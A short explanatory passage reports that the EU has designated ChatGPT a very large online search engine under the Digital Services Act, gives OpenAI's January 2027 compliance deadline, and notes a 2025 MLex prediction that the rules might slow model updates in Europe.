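The Digital Services Act, a newer EU law that mainly concerns illegal and harmful content, may affect how quickly updates arrive. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services. Before the designation, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote for the news service MLex that it might significantly slow OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's models, at least in Europe.
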